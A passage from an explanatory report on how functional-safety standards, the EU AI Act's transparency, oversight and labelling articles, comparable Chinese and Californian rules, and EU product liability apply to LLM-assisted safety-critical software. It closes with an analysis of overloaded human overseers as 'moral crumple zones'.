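| Railways (EN 50716) and industry (IEC 61508) | Class T3, for tools whose output ends up in the software; the company shows that it would catch the tool's errors | Class T2, for tools that could miss a fault but not create one; the company identifies how the tool could fail and guards against it |

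An aircraft company that didn't verify an LLM's code would need to qualify the LLM at level 1 for the most critical software. The standard is stricter for tools that write code than for tools that judge tests, because code-writing tools can add faults rather than just miss them.

The railway project described earlier combines a qualified tool with unqualified ones. According to Lecomte and Germain, CLEARSY's solver has a T2 certificate under EN 50128, the predecessor of EN 50716, and engineers can use it to verify software up to the strictest safety level. Claude's draft rules have no certificate, and neither does the converter that turns the track data into the solver's format, which CLEARSY developed with Claude's help. If the converter dropped a balise, the solver would report no error for it, so this part of the argument depends on the engineers who review the converted data.

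These tool rules weren't designed for LLMs, but they don't depend on how a tool works. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, covers the use of AI to develop safety functions but sets no requirements. Lu and colleagues list certification among the open challenges for the whole development process. Formal methods are one kind of check that suits AI-written drafts. EN 50716 highly recommends them at every safety level, whereas EN 50128 only recommended them at the lower levels.

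### Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies its main product requirements to "high-risk" AI systems. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and supplies it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it professionally.

Article 13 requires the provider to give deployers instructions that state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may cause harm, and the measures for human oversight.

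Article 14 covers oversight while the system is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the amended text, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

- understand its capabilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

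The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that monitors gas concentrations and shuts equipment down. Under Article 13, its provider might have to tell a chemical plant that the system was tested on methane but not hydrogen. Under Article 14, control room staff would need a way to override a wrong reading, and would need to know that they may be too quick to trust the system when it reports safe gas levels.

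A system can be high-risk under the Act if it has a use listed in Annex III, such as assessing job applicants. It can also be high-risk if it is a regulated product under Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product law requires an outside assessment. Being allowed to assess its own product because it follows official standards doesn't exempt a manufacturer from the high-risk category.

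Articles 13 and 14 of the Act apply directly to products in Section A of Annex I, such as lifts, medical devices and equipment for explosive atmospheres. Cars, aircraft and railways are in Section B, where only a few of the Act's articles apply and the requirements are to come through each industry's own law.

In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery to Section B. If the factory replaced its light curtain with an AI camera that looks for hands, the equivalent requirements would therefore come from machinery law. The Commission must add them to that law so that they apply by 2 August 2028.

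The same regulation postponed Articles 13 and 14, so neither applies yet as of December 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to products in Section A. A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a model, such as a gas monitor, before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

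### Does a coding assistant fall under them?

Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act normally don't apply when an engineer uses an LLM to draft a conveyor's stopping program, however dangerous a mistake in the program might be. The draft guidelines say that a safety component must be part of a product or intended to become part of one, and the LLM stays on the engineer's computer. The program does go into the conveyor, but it isn't an AI system because it follows fixed rules, whereas the Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs. Machinery law still covers the conveyor as a whole.

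The answer could depend on how the tool is used. An agent that rewrote the control program while the line was running might count as part of the machine, even if it ran on a remote server. A coding tool that rated developers for promotion would fall under Annex III, which lists the evaluation of workers.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a general-purpose system also counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. This is more likely to affect a general chatbot than a dedicated coding tool. The guidelines won't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), a newsletter, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version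 by the end of 2026.

Some duties extend to coding assistants. Companies that provide or use any AI system must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but since the July regulation they no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of understanding. A company could comply by training its reviewers without measuring how many defects they catch. Article 53 also requires developers of general-purpose models to document the models' capabilities and limits for companies that build products on them. The maker of a coding assistant receives that information, but the programmer who uses it doesn't necessarily.

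### Article 50 and generated content

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and it isn't limited to high-risk systems. Providers of chatbots must make sure people know they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious. Providers of generative systems must mark the text, images, audio and video they produce so that software can identify them as AI-generated. Systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to add these marks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

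The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* lists source code among the exceptions to the marking duty, along with very short strings, output that only machines process, and material that stays within industrial or product development. The law firm William Fry explains that the guidelines treat code as technical output unlikely to mislead anyone.

William Fry expects the exception to cover comments inside the code but not separate documentation. Conventus Law, a legal publication, interpreted an earlier draft the same way and gave README files, the introductory documents that come with software, as an example of text that still needs a mark. The retry function therefore needs no mark, but a manual that the agent wrote for the shops probably does. The agent's provider, not the checkout company, would have to add the mark.

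Deployers have a separate duty to visibly label deepfakes and AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The text needs no label if it has had human review or editorial control and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. The Commission defines human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, so checking the spelling isn't enough.

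If a firm today published a report in the EU like Deloitte's on Australia's welfare system, a specialist's review of its substance would probably remove the need for an AI label, even if the specialist missed an invented reference. Readers of an unlabelled report can't tell that a model wrote it, so they have less reason to check the references themselves.

On 10 June, the European Commission also published the final version of its voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Companies that sign it can rely on its measures to show that they comply, while others have to justify their own methods and may get more questions from regulators. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Commission found no single technique good enough, so providers have to combine several, such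 as metadata and watermarks.

China and California have comparable rules. China's measures date from March 2025. California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024 and later delayed its start.

| | EU | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | August 2026 | September 2025 | August 2026 |
| Content | Text, images, audio, video | Text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes | Images, audio, video |
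| Hidden marks | Providers add them | Providers add them to the file's metadata | Providers with over a million monthly users add them |
| Visible labels | Deployers label deepfakes and some public-interest text | Providers label content that could mislead the public | Providers give users the option to add one |
| Source code | Excluded | Not listed separately from text | Outside the law's scope |

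China also requires online platforms to look for the marks and warn users about suspected AI content, and California requires large providers to offer a free detection tool. Utah's narrower law covers conversations, and requires a business to disclose that a customer is dealing with AI if the customer clearly asks.

None of these laws was designed to warn people about mistakes. A warning about limits, such as the conveyor's 60 kg load, has to come from product law, a contract or the supplier's initiative.

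### Who pays for the damage

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. If the conveyor's stopping program fails and the belt crushes a hand, the manufacturer is liable whether a model or an engineer wrote the faulty line. Recording which engineer approved the program doesn't transfer that liability to the engineer.

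A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. Records of the tests and corrections are therefore useful legally as well as technically, though they may also show that the manufacturer knew about a fault.

The directive covers injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss. If the payment function charged a customer twice, the customer would have to rely on payment law or the contract with the shop.

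### The overseer who can only take the blame

A legal duty to appoint an overseer can create a job that nobody could do well. Suppose one operator handles 240 warnings from gas monitors in an eight-hour shift. Checking each warning properly takes ten minutes, so checking them all would take 40 hours. The operator dismisses most of them at a glance, including one for a real leak. The log records who dismissed it, but not that there was no time to check it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

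In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Johannes Walter of the ZEW economic research institute says too many people see human oversight as "a panacea" and stop worrying about AI once someone is checking it. Dhanorkar and colleagues likewise argue that legal frameworks assume oversight is feasible without examining what it involves in practice. They note that developers often oversee agents on several projects at once and under time pressure.

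*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on the provider and neglects design and working conditions as causes of automation bias. For example, the gas monitor's provider can put a warning in the manual, but the plant decides how many warnings each operator gets. The paper also argues that Article 14's requirement on awareness of the bias is likely to be hard to enforce. Awareness may not help much anyway, since participants in the coding-agent experiment described earlier left most silent defects unfixed despite a warning about the supplied checks.

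Defenders of the EU AI Act can point out that it requires more than appointing an overseer in name. Article 14 says people must be able to oversee a system "effectively", so a provider that designs a system nobody could understand would break the law even if every customer appointed an overseer. Article 26, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems* reproduces, requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them as needed. A plant would violate Article 26 if the operator overseeing the system had no authority to shut the equipment down.

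Article 26 addresses the objection about authority better than the one about time. It doesn't explicitly mention time. "Support" could include it, but the article also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so the plant could argue that assigning someone 240 warnings a shift is a staffing decision.

The Act's fines apply to companies, and the Commission says that employees who work under a company's control aren't separate deployers. A regulator would therefore fine the plant's owner and not the operator. The operator could still be dismissed, or prosecuted under national law.

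An overseer can also be useful without judging every output. An operator who can't investigate 240 warnings can still stop the plant if the monitors go blank or three neighbouring ones give conflicting readings. It is unfair for the employer to expect the operator to catch errors that only a ten-minute check would reveal.

The strongest protection would be to measure whether the oversight works. A plant could record how long operators have for each warning and how often they override the system, and simulate leaks to see how many they catch. If they caught only 12 of 40 simulated leaks, the plant would have evidence that it needs more staff or fewer false warnings, and the operators would have evidence in their defence. Functional-safety standards already apply similar reasoning to tools. A company can't rely on a later check to catch a tool's error without grounds to believe that the check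 would find it.

Article 14 sets no such test. The technical standards that should explain how to comply with it are late, so their drafters still have time to add such a test. The European Parliament and Council gave the standards' delay as one reason for the postponement.
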